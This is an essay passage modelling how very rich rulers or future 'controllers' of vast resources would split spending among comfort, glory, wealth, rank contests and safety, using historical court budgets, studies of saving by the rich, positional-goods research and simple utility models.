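The Mughal figure exceeds 100 per cent either because the estimates contain errors or because some people lived below subsistence for a time. Elites in most of these societies took much of what they could, which counts against the idea that they stopped once they were comfortable. But thousands of landlords, officials and officers shared the proceeds, so a high ratio doesn't mean that any one household had a large income.

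These budgets were also tiny compared with those possible in the long-term future. China had at least 350 million people in 1880, and Milanovic and colleagues put subsistence at $300 per person a year in 1990 prices. An emperor who took everything above subsistence would have received roughly $80 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of the $100 trillion that the imaginary ruler in earlier sections controls.

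### Augustus's bedroom

Augustus, the first Roman emperor, wrote an account of his achievements to be inscribed in front of his tomb. This account, the *Res Gestae*, puts his gifts to the treasury, the citizens of Rome and discharged soldiers at 600 million denarii, enough to pay about 2.7 million ordinary legionaries for a year at 225 denarii each. The biographer Suetonius, writing about a century later, says that Augustus slept in the same bedroom for more than forty years.

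By the rule about secrecy, the bedroom counts as comfort and the inscription as glory. The gifts are harder to classify. They met real needs, but they also bought the loyalty of the army and the crowd, which worked only because people knew who was paying. Suetonius had reasons to praise a frugal emperor, so his description of the bedroom is weaker evidence than financial records would be.

### The emperor's separate purse

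China's last dynasty, the Qing, comes closer to having such accounts because it kept the emperor's household money separate from the state's. Feng (2025), in *When the imperial household hollowed out the state*, explains that the Board of Revenue collected the main taxes, while the Imperial Household Department drew its income from estates, monopolies, interest on loans to merchants, and "surplus" taxes on salt and trade.

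Between 1821 and 1851, the imperial household received 400,000 to 500,000 taels of silver a year in interest from salt merchants in one region. This was its largest source of income, making up between 50 and 60 per cent of the total at around that time by Feng's figures, which implies a total of roughly 700,000 to 1 million taels a year. The state collected more than 20 million taels a year from the land tax alone in the same period, so the household's income was equivalent to at most about 5 per cent of land tax revenue and a smaller share of all state revenue. The household's income also fed the Forbidden City's guards and staff, so the emperor's own comforts cost less still.

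The separation kept some spending out of the accounts. In 1768, salt merchants paid 4.67 million taels towards an imperial tour of the south, several times what the household received in a year in the early nineteenth century. Such a tour served mostly glory and government, since the emperor went to be seen and to inspect.

From 1768 to 1857 the Qing imperial household never asked the Board of Revenue for money, and it often sent silver the other way to pay for wars and flood relief. The Daoguang emperor (r. 1820–1850) cut court spending, including his own, to unprecedented lows. These cuts may reflect a shortage of money rather than satisfied desires, because the household's income was shrinking at the time. Feng finds that emperors were strictest about keeping household and state funds separate when revenue fell. In the prosperous eighteenth century, court spending had risen and the household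 had found new sources of income to cover it.

The separation ended after the Taiping rebels captured the lower Yangtze in 1853. The household melted three golden bells into bars, and by the end of the year its main vault held only 1,500 taels. From 1857 until 1908, it took money from the state. Feng blames this partly on hereditary staff whom the household could not dismiss, and partly on the lack of any institution that could refuse the throne. So a court's spending can rise because of the thousands of people who depend on it, even if the ruler personally wants nothing more.

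### Seven hundred rooms

Louis XIV's palace at Versailles has 700 rooms, 2,153 windows and 67,000 square metres of floor, according to Smarthistory's *Louis le Vau, André le Nôtre, and Charles le Brun*. If the king had spent 16 waking hours a day walking from room to room, he would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Smarthistory says the palace was meant above all to emphasise his importance, and that it moved the seat of government away from the troublesome noble families of Paris. Almost all of the floor space would have lost its purpose if nobody else had known about it.

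Popular accounts of what Versailles cost disagree. A caption in NZ Herald's *Palace of Versailles, Paris, France* puts the palace's running costs at a quarter of the French state's income under Louis XIV but gives no source. Kampmann, in *The Sun King's Red Book of Household Accounts*, argues that the palace was much less wasteful than people think, and that Louis used an account book to help balance the state's budget. Firmer figures come from the accounts that Louis XVI's ministers drew up in 1788, in which the court took about 6 per cent of state spending, interest and other debt costs about half, and the armed forces and diplomacy about a quarter.

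The identifiable cost of the French court was around a twentieth of state spending, and the Qing household's income was less than a twentieth of state revenue. The larger sums went to armies, debts from earlier wars, and building. Some of that was ordinary government spending, but wars and monuments also served rulers' glory, and no accounts show how much of the money was spent for that purpose.

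At very large budgets, the desire for glory matters more than the desire for comfort, because the body limits how much comfort a person can enjoy. If a ruler wants a pyramid and his satisfaction is proportional to its height, a pyramid twice as tall needs eight times as much stone. His satisfaction therefore grows with the cube root of spending, as it did for research into new goods, and the ruler with $100 trillion would again spend everything. If he cared about the amount of stone instead, his satisfaction would be proportional to spending, and even a galaxy's worth of stone would not satisfy the desire.

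A bigger monument brings a ruler more glory only if people admire it. A ruler who wanted more admiration than the existing population could give might have to support a larger population, which could take more resources than building the monument.

### Fortunes that outgrow spending

Today's very rich have more things to buy than Louis XIV did, and they pay fewer soldiers. Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. In 2018–2020 the average household in the group had about $8 billion in wealth. Each year it paid about $100 million in taxes (1.3 per cent of its wealth) and gave about $50 million to charity (0.6 per cent). Taxes were 24 per cent of its income and gifts were 11 per cent, counting its share of the profits of companies it owned as income.

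Balkir and colleagues did not measure what these households spent on themselves, judging it negligible beside the growth in wealth. They describe saving rates at the top as tending towards 100 per cent. This is plausible because a household with average wealth for the group had an income of about $440 million, so spending $50 million a year on houses, staff and travel would have used only 11 per cent of it.

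Saving rates rise steadily below that level too. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2000), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, found that households with higher lifetime incomes save a larger fraction of their income. In one set of estimates from the 2004 version, the second-highest fifth of households saves 17 per cent of its income, the top fifth 24 per cent, the top twentieth 37 per cent and the top hundredth 51 per cent.

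Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020), in *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, found that saving by the richest 1 per cent of Americans has surged since the 1980s. In their slides, they put the increase at 3 to 4 per cent of national income a year. *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (2025) gives figures from a later version of the paper, in which the group's saving rate rose from about 43 per cent of disposable income to over 54 per cent, so the share they consumed fell from about 57 to under 46 per cent. But their incomes grew by far more than the roughly 25 per cent needed to offset this, and their consumption still rose in absolute terms rather than levelling off.

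Much of this "saving" involved no decision to put money aside. Balkir and colleagues found that profits kept inside companies explain only 14 per cent of the rise in the share prices of the public companies that the top 400 own. Most of the rest came from investors valuing the shares more highly. A founder whose shares triple in price counts as having saved the gain, but may be unable to spend it without giving up control of the company. Revaluation explains only part of the pattern, however. *Do the Rich Really Save More*, a 2025 study, excluded accumulated capital gains and still found that the tenth of households with the highest lifetime earnings held more wealth relative to those earnings than others did.

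Many luxury purchases also count as saving. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, points out that art, estates, jewellery and sports teams are assets that their owners can resell. Someone who swaps $100 million in shares for a painting has consumed nothing by an economist's measure, although they bought it for themselves. Even a newly built estate, which uses up land, labour and materials, would be counted mostly as wealth.

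### Enough to spend, or never enough to own

The rich may save because they have all the consumption they want. Carroll quotes the oil magnate H. L. Hunt, then the richest man in the world, as saying that for practical purposes a person with $200,000 a year was as well off as he was. Carroll also calculates that when Bill Gates was worth $40 billion, he would have had to spend over $10 million a day on goods and services that leave no asset behind to stop his fortune growing, assuming a 10 per cent return.

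They may also save because they want wealth itself. Hunt also said, "Money's just a way of keeping score." Others Carroll quotes wanted power, and Cornelius Vanderbilt warned that anyone who gave away surplus money gave away control with it. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson each promised himself he would retire at a certain level of wealth, but kept going after reaching it.

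Why the rich leave wealth unspent matters a great deal for the long-term future. If they already consume all they want, the remaining wealth is of no selfish use to them, and even a weak concern for others could determine how they use it. If they want to own the wealth itself, they lose something they value by giving it away.

Carroll's model allows both motives at once. A person divides lifetime wealth W between consumption c and wealth that they never spend. Consumption has a curvature of 2, so its marginal utility is 1/c². Unspent wealth has a curvature of 1, with an added constant that makes the first dollar of it worth only a limited amount, so its marginal utility is 1/(W − c + 1). Setting the two equal gives

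c² + c = W + 1

A person whose wealth is 1 or less spends all of it, because consumption is worth more than holding anything back. Above that level, the share consumed falls quickly.

| Lifetime wealth | Consumption | Share consumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 11 | 3 | 27% |
| 109 | 10 | 9% |
| 10,099 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,999 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

This is the earlier rule that most of the budget goes to the desire that fades most slowly. As Carroll explains, the person therefore need not be especially greedy.

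*Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (Ma and Toda, 2025) proves a general result for people who like wealth for its own sake and whose income and investments are uncertain. The result depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra wealth (curvature δ) and extra consumption (curvature γ) declines. If δ is smaller than γ, consumption eventually grows in proportion to wealth raised to the power δ/γ, so its share of wealth falls towards zero. If the two are equal, the share normally settles at a positive level. If δ is larger, the liking for wealth, however strong, stops affecting consumption among the very rich.

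They estimated δ/γ from how quickly large fortunes and large spenders become rare. In their figures for the very rich, the number of people falls by a factor of about 2.6 with each doubling of wealth, and by a factor of nearly 11 with each doubling of consumption. Those rates match if consumption grows as wealth to the power 0.41, which means that a person with twice the wealth spends about a third more. If consumption stopped rising at some level, big spenders would cluster there, but in these figures they become steadily rarer as spending increases. But data on household spending seldom include billionaires, who might behave differently.

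In a model where people like having wealth, the saving rate is 18 per cent at the threshold of the top 5 per cent of the wealth distribution, 28 per cent at the threshold of the top 1 per cent and 53 per cent at the threshold of the top 0.1 per cent. When the liking for wealth is removed from the model, the very rich spend far more than their income, which real rich people don't do.

If the same exponent held at any scale, someone who became a billion times richer would spend about 5,000 times as much. A person with $1 billion who spent $10 million a year would end up with a billion billion dollars and spend about $50 billion a year, or one twenty-millionth of their wealth.

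This supports the argument that selfish consumption will take a small share, but the desire to hold wealth for its own sake is selfish too. Ma and Toda set γ at 1, which makes δ, the curvature of the desire for wealth, 0.41. With that curvature and the usual weight on impartial spending, a ruler would give nothing away until they had about $3 × 10²⁷, which is more than the output of a star on the crude scale used earlier. However, the evidence determines only the ratio of δ to γ. If γ were 2, δ would be 0.82 and the ruler would start giving at about $50 trillion. The owner of a galaxy would reach either sum almost at once and give away nearly everything else, provided that the impartial desire was linear and the curvature of the desire for wealth didn't fall.

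### What would tell them apart

Saving rates alone can't show whether people save because they have consumed all they want or because they want wealth. Ma and Toda prove that a simple model in which people want to leave money when they die is mathematically identical to one in which they enjoy holding it. Carroll acknowledges that a love of status, power or philanthropy would have the same effect on saving. Ma and Toda's *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* (2020) shows that saving rates can approach 100 per cent for people with ordinary preferences who face enough investment risk, though their newer paper cites doubts that real investments meet the conditions for this result.

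Carroll first tested whether the rich are only saving for their own later spending. People saving for that reason could buy an annuity, which pays an income until death in exchange for a lump sum. The average American household with someone over 65 held about 55 per cent of its wealth in annuities or similar assets, counting pensions and the value of its home. For the richest 1 per cent the figure was 10 per cent. The richest also did not noticeably run down their wealth in old age. These findings count against later spending as the motive but fit the other two, since a person who already has all the consumption they want has no reason to buy more income.

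Saving for children is another possible motive, but only 4 per cent of the wealthy households in a 1992 survey put leaving an inheritance among their five main reasons to save. In a separate survey question, essentially none of the wealthy old people without children said that they spent more than their income, although the sample included few such people. Unlike Carroll, Dynan and colleagues found that bequests and precaution fit their data, while explanations based on tastes that change with income did not. But their data included few people as rich as those whose saving Carroll was trying to explain, and precaution is a weak motive for someone with billions, since few emergencies cost that much. In *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics*, the motive to save for emergencies also weakens as wealth grows.

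Giving is more revealing. People who have bought all they want for themselves and care at all about others have no selfish reason to keep the rest, so they would be expected to give it away now. This is especially true in the United States, where only charitable gifts made during life reduce income tax. Yet people often wait until they die. The legal economist Louis Kaplow explains this by supposing that people enjoy accumulating wealth, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship. In his model, people who value wealth for its own sake consume less and give less while alive, and so leave more behind.

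The top 400's giving supports the same conclusion. They give away 0.6 per cent of their wealth a year, and at that rate would need almost 400 years to give away 90 per cent of their fortunes, even if the fortunes never grew. Carnegie gave away more than 90 per cent of his before he died. But some of the 400 may be waiting because they expect to do more good with a larger sum later, as Christiano's patient altruists would, and others may fear losing control of their companies.

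A direct test would be to offer very rich people a guaranteed income that covered everything they now buy, and let them keep all the control they have over their companies, if they gave the rest of their wealth to a cause they support. Anyone who had no further desire to consume should accept, and anyone who refused would want the wealth itself or the safety or rank it brings. Researchers could at least ask the question in a survey, though respondents would have nothing at stake, as in Bain's imaginary lottery.

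People can also satisfy a desire to own something without always stopping others from using it. Mian and colleagues found that about half of the financial assets that rich Americans accumulated were claims on the debts of households and the government. The rich got larger balances and other people got houses and public services, though the borrowers owed the money back. A controller who wanted only to be recorded as the owner of a galaxy might let billions of people live in it. One who wanted to keep it untouched, or to be able to take it back at any time, would leave much less for others.

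### What was never for sale

Rulers may have spent little on comfort because much of what they would have wanted had not been invented, just as Rothschild could not buy antibiotics. Today's billionaires can buy far more, yet they still appear to spend a small share of what they own. This is some evidence that spending on ordinary goods doesn't keep up with wealth, even as new goods are invented. The evidence is limited because most new goods, such as phones, are made for mass markets, and the ones billionaires buy are much the same as anyone else's.

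Rulers also had to use their surplus to stay in power. A king who spent less on his army than his neighbour did could lose everything, so a small household budget might reflect military threats rather than modest tastes. A controller with no rivals would not have this reason to limit personal consumption, but would also have no need to build palaces to impress rivals.

The desires that seem least likely to saturate barely appear in royal spending records, because no amount of money could satisfy them. The ancient historian Sima Qian reports that China's First Emperor, who already had palaces and an empire, sent expeditions across the sea to find a drug that would prevent death. None brought it back, and the best-known expedition never returned.

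## Rank among a few rivals

Versailles impressed visitors partly because other kings had smaller palaces. Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that "men do not desire to be rich, but richer than other men". Keynes suspected that such relative needs might have no limit. How much it takes to satisfy them depends on what other people have, so two controllers who want to outdo each other could spend far more than either would alone.

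### Rank, comfort and power

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it, such as a winner's medal, which would mean nothing if every runner got one. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in 1976 but used it more broadly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, takes Hirsch to have meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. These goods need not involve rank. For example, a stretch of coast gives its owner the same access to the sea whatever other people own.

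The economist Robert Frank uses the term "positional goods" for goods that people value largely by comparing them with others of the same kind. His definition covers more than rank among people, since headphones can sound worse once their owner has tried a better pair. Thorstein Veblen's 1899 term "conspicuous consumption" is narrower and means spending that displays wealth to win esteem.

One way to tell a desire for rank from other motives is to imagine that a controller's gardens stay the same while a rival's double in size. If the controller doesn't mind, they wanted the gardens for comfort. If they mind only because the rival can now outbid or attack them, they want power as a means to something else, just as a litigant wants a better lawyer than the other side's in order to win the case. If they mind even though the rival could never affect them, they want rank.

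Fixed supply can push up spending even when no one desires rank. There is only one Earth, for example, and several controllers might want it for its own sake. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models people who buy a good that automation makes cheaper and a good in fixed supply. Automation raises the price of the fixed good only if people end up using fewer real resources on the automated good. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when the desire for the automated good has a curvature above 1. But bidding for the Earth, like bidding for a beach, would use up almost no resources, whereas a contest for rank can use up whatever the rivals put into it.

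### How much people mind being behind

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 and other people $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than other people.

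*Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) reports a similar pattern for houses. Most people would rather have 3,000 square feet when others have 2,000 than 4,000 when others have 6,000. People care less about how their holidays compare, as with the Harvard students who preferred four weeks to two. Frank concludes that people compete over houses at the expense of leisure. He notes that the median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the growth that standard theories predicted from middle earners' incomes.

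These choices were hypothetical. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how a survey is structured and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show that they care more about real income than relative income.

Luttmer used reported happiness instead of imagined choices. His data came from a survey of about 10,000 Americans, interviewed in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. He compared how happy they said they were, on a seven-point scale, with earnings in their local area of about 150,000 people. In the simplest comparison, doubling household income went with a rise of about 0.14 points in happiness, and doubling average local income went with an equal fall.

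Luttmer then tested other explanations. Rich areas might attract unhappy people, so he followed the same people over time. The effect stayed about the same size, though it became less certain. High local prices did not explain it either. The effect was stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours, and people reacted mainly to neighbours with the same level of education. In his more careful estimates, a person's own income mattered somewhat more than their neighbours' income, so people would probably still feel better off if everyone's income rose together.

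A later study, *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016), complicates this. It finds in Gallup data that people do better when those in their immediate area are richer and worse when those in the wider region are. Rich neighbours can pay for better public services, which may outweigh the unpleasant comparison. Controllers who each owned a galaxy would get little from one another's parks and schools, so they might feel only the unpleasant comparison.

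Boyce, Brown and Moore, in *Money and Happiness* (not Killingsworth's paper of the same name), tested whether people care about their exact rank. They used 86,679 answers from a British household survey and ranked each person's income from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Going from bottom to top added 0.29 standard deviations to life satisfaction. When the analysis also included the logarithm of income, rank had about the same effect and income had none.

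However, a person's rank rises with their income, so the data can barely separate the two. Rank and personal characteristics such as age and health together explained 8.38 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction, and income and the same characteristics explained 8.26 per cent. Rank within a country also can't explain why people in richer countries rate their lives more highly.

The same British data suggest that people above a person in the ranking count 1.75 times as much as people below. This matters more in a small group. By Boyce and colleagues' formula, the middle person of three would feel ranked at 0.36 on the scale instead of 0.5. Someone who had been ahead of almost everyone could therefore feel a sharp loss of rank after joining a group of three controllers. Frank argues that evolution would have made people care most about local rivals, since falling behind them could mean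 starving in a famine or finding no partner.

The top person may have much less to gain. *Mobile but Miserable* (Allmis, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) models people who lose satisfaction when their friends consume more than they do but gain none from being ahead. The model could explain why greater social mobility goes with higher well-being in the least mobile third of American counties (a correlation of 0.27) but slightly lower well-being in the most mobile third (−0.08). These correlations are weak and have other possible explanations. If the model is right, a controller with a secure lead has no reason to increase it.

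### What two rivals would spend

Suppose two controllers spend x and y on display, such as by turning stars into monuments. A standard model of contests gives the first controller a share x/(x+y) of the prestige between them. Let s be what having all the prestige would be worth to each, and w the value of one unit of resources in its best other use. The first controller then gains

s · x/(x+y) − w · x

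and the second gains the same with x and y swapped. One more unit of display adds s·y/(x+y)² to the first controller's satisfaction, or s/(4x) when the two spend equally. Each keeps spending until this has fallen to w, so each spends

x = s/(4w)

For example, if all the prestige is worth as much to each controller as a million stars put to other uses, each will spend 250,000 stars. Each gets half the prestige, as they would have if both had spent one star. Each controller has spent half of what their share of the prestige is worth to them.

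If w stays the same, rivals with a thousand galaxies each spend the same 250,000 stars as rivals with one galaxy each. But if w falls tenfold, spending rises tenfold. If all the prestige were worth as much as a trillion stars put to other uses, each rival would want to spend 250 billion. An owner with a galaxy of 100 billion stars would spend all of them and get half the prestige.

Something similar happens in the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* explains that in the original version, any forces held back are lost, so both commanders commit everything.

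How far w falls depends on what else the controllers want. The table assumes that the rivals have equal budgets and that their satisfaction from everything else follows the isoelastic curve. One unit of resources is the amount each rival would spend on the contest if their other desires were linear.

| Curvature of other desires | Share spent on rivalry, budget of 100 | Budget of 10,000 | Budget of 1 million |
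|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Between equal rivals, the marginal utility of display falls as 1/x, as it does for a logarithmic desire. The desire for prestige has a ceiling because nobody can have more than all of it, but spending on it has no ceiling. A linear impartial desire, however weak, keeps w from falling below a fixed level, so the share of the budget spent on rivalry shrinks as the budget grows. Without a linear impartial desire, nearly the whole budget could go to rivalry once the controllers had all the comfort they wanted.

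The British data give a crude estimate of s. Moving from last to first in the income ranking was associated with about 2.9 times as large a gain in life satisfaction as a one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income. If personal spending has a curvature of 1, s is about 2.9. With the usual weight of 5 × 10⁻¹² on impartial spending, each of two rivals with $100 trillion would spend about $145 billion on the contest, or 0.15 per cent of their wealth. But this estimate assumes that income matters apart from rank, which Boyce and colleagues doubt. The data also come from people who compare themselves with thousands of others, and two controllers might care much more about beating each other.

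There is some evidence that wealth makes people compete less. Chowdhury and coauthors ran a laboratory contest in which people who received a fixed payment regardless of the outcome bid less than people who did not. This is probably because the prize was money, which matters less to someone who already has more of it. Wealth may not have the same effect when people compete for rank, because money doesn't make up for ranking second.

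*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) models a whole society in which people care about how their consumption of one visible good ranks against everyone else's. When the society gets richer, almost everyone spends more on that good, and people at any given income are worse off than before.

### The race to be tallest

In 1929 the architects William Van Alen and H. Craig Severance, former partners, were competing in New York to put up the world's tallest building. Severance's tower at 40 Wall Street reached 283 metres. To win, Van Alen had workers secretly assemble a 56-metre spire inside the crown of the Chrysler Building. They raised it in October, bringing the building to 319 metres.

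The Chrysler Building held the height record for less than a year after it opened. The Empire State Building's developers had planned a tower about a metre taller, then added a 61-metre mast for mooring airships. Their building opened in 1931 at 381 metres, and airships never used the mast for regular service.

The spire made up 18 per cent of the Chrysler Building's height and the mast 16 per cent of the Empire State's, and neither had much space to rent. But most of each building was offices, and a famous tower could attract tenants, so the extra height was not only for rank. The race then stopped for about forty years. In the model, w rose because the Depression made money much more valuable in other uses. For controllers who had nothing else they wanted to buy, w would stay low.

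### When a truce would hold

If two rivals agreed to spend almost nothing, each would still have half the prestige and would get twice the net gain they would get by competing. But each would be tempted to cheat, because spending slightly more than the other would bring nearly all the prestige.

Suppose the contest repeats, and rivals take one period to notice cheating and respond. A cheat gets s for one period and s/4 in each period after that, while rivals who keep the truce each get s/2 every period. Keeping the truce is then worthwhile if the rivals value each period at least two-thirds as much as the one before. If the truce lets each rival spend a quarter of what they would spend in the contest, cheating brings less, and they need to value each period only 40 per cent as much as the one before.

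An agreement to limit displays of status is easier to sustain among a small elite. With n equal rivals competing for the same total prestige, each must value the next period at least n/(n+1) as much as the present one, which is about 91 per cent for ten rivals and 99 per cent for a hundred. Larger groups have more reason to agree, though, since ten rivals waste 80 per cent more resources in total than two do. Patient controllers who can see each other's monuments could meet these conditions easily. Hidden displays would be a problem, as with the spire assembled secretly inside the Chrysler Building.

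Unequal rivals may find it harder to agree, because a truce that freezes ranks leaves someone permanently behind. In the Washington naval treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to keep their battleship fleets in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 and scrapped many ships. Battleships are hard to hide and take years to build, which made cheating easier to detect. But Japan came to resent its lower limit, and the treaty ended in 1936. The three countries also cared about defence, so the treaty was only partly a truce over rank.

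The leader may object too. Hopkins (2021) finds in *Cardinal Sins?* that well-designed restraint can benefit everyone if people are rivalrous, but that it makes the rich worse off if falling behind hurts people more than being ahead pleases them. The British finding about upward comparisons suggests that falling behind may commonly have the stronger effect.

### Tokens, ladders and absent rivals

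Rivals might compete for things that use hardly any resources, such as titles, medals or digital collectibles. *NFTs as a Data-Rich Test Bed* (2025) models NFTs (tradable certificates of ownership for digital items) as status goods that people buy to be seen with. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will seek status more as abundance meets their other needs, and that they will treat proof that a human made something as a luxury.

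Cheaper display does not by itself reduce spending in the contest model. If a monument costs a tenth as much, each rival builds ten times as many and still spends s/(4w). Tokens save resources only if their number is fixed, because rivals then bid up the price and the money goes to the seller. The two controllers might sell tokens to each other and end up with what they started with. But a controller who loses the contest for tokens may say that the number of galaxies is what really counts.

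Rivals could also compete to be the most generous. *Polycentric status contests* (2026) argues that markets tend to turn the most damaging status competitions into more beneficial competitions for prestige. If two controllers competed to fund the happiest civilisation, their motive would be selfish, but their spending would help other people. *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society* (2024) models a game in which people can seek status by creating wealth or by fighting over existing wealth. In that game, the effect of caring more about status depends partly on how secure property rights are.

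*Polycentric status contests* also finds that markets tend to split the worst kinds of positional goods into competing hierarchies, so more people can be near the top of one. A Cato Institute essay gives the example of hippies, skaters and computer nerds, who each thought their own group was the coolest. Such splitting reduces spending on status only if people care about different hierarchies. If two controllers care equally about ten kinds of display, each spends a tenth as much on each kind as they would if there were only one, and the same in total. If there are two kinds and each controller cares ten times as much about a different one, each spends about a third as much in total as they would with only one kind.

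A single ruler of everything would have no living rival. In the model, even the smallest monument would earn that ruler all the prestige, so the ruler spends almost nothing on rank. But rulers have also competed with the dead. Egypt's kings had no equals at home, yet over roughly a century their pyramids grew from Djoser's 62 metres to Sneferu's 105 and Khufu's 147. Khafre's was about three metres lower than Khufu's but looked taller because it stood on higher ground. The next large pyramid, Menkaure's, was only about 65 metres high. The kings left no record of wanting to beat one another, and religion or a shortage of money may explain much of the pattern. In a later legend, the emperor Justinian enters his new church of Hagia Sophia and boasts that he has outdone Solomon.

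Surpassing a dead rival takes fewer resources than surpassing a living one, because the dead can't respond. If a predecessor used y resources, the ruler's best choice is to use √(s·y/w) − y. Suppose that s/w is a million stars and the predecessor's monument used one star's worth of resources, far more than any king has ever had. The ruler would use 999 stars, compared with 250,000 against a living rival. The owner of a galaxy could surpass every ruler in history with a tiny fraction of its stars.

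Competing with future rivals costs more. Suppose a ruler wants to keep half the prestige after a successor with the same tastes and resources has had a chance to respond. In the model, the ruler's best choice is again s/(4w), as if the successor were already alive and competing. A ruler who cared about rank after death could avoid that cost only by ensuring that nobody with comparable resources ever followed, which might take far more than building monuments.

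## Safety and insurance against loss

A ruler who doesn't want a comparably strong successor may be afraid as well as vain, since that successor could take everything the ruler has. Fear can make even someone with modest tastes want unlimited resources. Thomas Hobbes (1651), in *Of the Difference of Manners*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He thought greed was only one cause, because many people who could be content with moderate power can't be sure of keeping what they have unless they get more.

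An owner might want a garden of ten stars and nothing else. If a neighbour with a hundred stars might seize it, the owner needs defences to match a hundred stars, and if the neighbour later has a million, the owner needs far more. The owner's desire for security therefore keeps growing with the neighbour's resources, even though the desire for the garden itself has saturated.

Hobbes thought that the fear of losing power could end. In his account, kings secure their power with laws at home and wars abroad, and then they want something new, such as fame from conquest, sensual pleasure, or admiration for their skill in some art. This implies that spending on safety has a limit, even though a king's wants as a whole do not.

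### What another year is worth

Illness threatens even people who are safe from others. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) tried to explain why the share of resources Americans spent on health rose from 5.2 per cent in 1950 to 15.4 per cent in 2000. They argue that a third car adds little enjoyment to a year of life, while an extra year gives a person more time to enjoy everything they already have.

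In their simplest model, everyone faces the same risk of death at every age. A person divides a yearly income between consumption c and health spending h, which buys a life expectancy of x years. Lifetime utility is x · u(c), the number of years times the utility of each. With a curvature η of 2,

u(c) = b − 1/c

Adding a constant to a utility scale usually changes nothing, but here b matters. Being dead counts as zero, so b sets how much better than death a year can be. The best split of income is

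h/c = (% gain in life expectancy from 1% more health spending) ÷ (% gain in yearly utility from 1% more consumption)

The denominator of this fraction shrinks as people get richer. If b is 1, a 1 per cent rise in consumption raises yearly utility by 0.11 per cent for someone who consumes 10 units, but by only 0.01 per cent for someone who consumes 100. The first person would pay 90 units for one more year of life, and the second would pay 9,900. So the share of income spent on health grows unless the returns to health spending fall at least as fast as the denominator.

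In support of this, Hall and Jones cite studies in which the value of a statistical life grew about twice as fast as income. But studies of individual Americans find that health spending rises much less than proportionally with income. Hall and Jones suspect that insurance hides the effect by limiting people's choices. If so, we can learn little from the studies of individuals about a controller who can order any treatment or pay for the invention of new ones.

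Hall and Jones then estimated a fuller model from American death rates. In most of their runs, the share of spending on health that would make Americans best off exceeds 30 per cent by 2050, and the estimates range from 23 to 45 per cent. When η is barely above 1, the best share falls slowly over time, because extra consumption keeps more of its value as incomes rise.

Actual US health spending has risen since, but unevenly. It was 13.3 per cent of GDP in 2000, 17.2 per cent in 2010, 19.5 per cent in the pandemic year of 2020 and 17.3 per cent in 2022, according to Conversable Economist's *US Health Care Expenditures* (2025). The official figure for 2024 is 18.0 per cent (CMS, *NHE Fact Sheet*), and Altarum's *HSEI Spending Brief August 2026* (2026) estimates 18.3 per cent for June 2026. Government projections reach 20.6 per cent in 2034 (summarised in CRFB, *National Health Expenditures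 Continue to Rise*).

At the projected pace, health spending would reach about 24 or 25 per cent of GDP in 2050. Hall and Jones leave investment out of total spending, which raises their figures, so the comparable number is closer to 28 per cent, slightly below their typical result. However, an ageing population explains part of the projected rise, and the health share did not grow during a decade in which incomes did, which is evidence against a steady shift from comfort to survival.

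### Spending s to live s/k years

Suppose a person's yearly risk of death is k/s, where s is their yearly spending on safety and k is a constant. If the risk is the same every year, their expected remaining life is 1 divided by the risk, or s/k years. With k at $100, spending $10,000 a year leaves a 1 per cent yearly risk and an expected 100 years, and spending $20,000 gives 200 years. Someone whose comforts are saturated, and who values every year equally, therefore has a desire for safety that is linear in spending.

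Medicine gives much lower returns. Hall and Jones estimate that doubling health spending would cut deaths from causes other than accidents and homicide by about a quarter in the most responsive age groups, but by only 3 per cent among the oldest people. Yet in their simple model, spending on safety displaces spending on comfort even at the lower rate of return. The table sets b at 1 and measures spending in multiples of the amount that makes life barely worth living.

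| Yearly budget | Share spent on safety if doubling it doubles expected life | Share spent on safety if doubling it adds 3% to expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 95% |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Safety spending crowds out comfort more easily than it crowds out impartial spending. If doubling safety spending adds only 3 per cent to expected life, the desire for safety has a curvature of about 0.96. With the usual weight on impartial spending, the ruler with $100 trillion would then stop spending on safety at roughly $630 billion. If doubling safety spending adds about a third, as it would if spending extended life at every age as much as it does in the most responsive age groups, the curvature is 0.6 and the ruler would keep everything.

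These calculations treat the budget as an income that lasts as long as the person does. If the person instead has a fixed stock of resources, doubling their expected life means using twice as much each year for twice as many years, which takes four times the stock. Expected life then grows with the square root of the stock, a curvature of 0.5. As before, the ruler would keep everything at that curvature, but the owner of a single star would keep almost nothing.

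### The risk that money cannot remove

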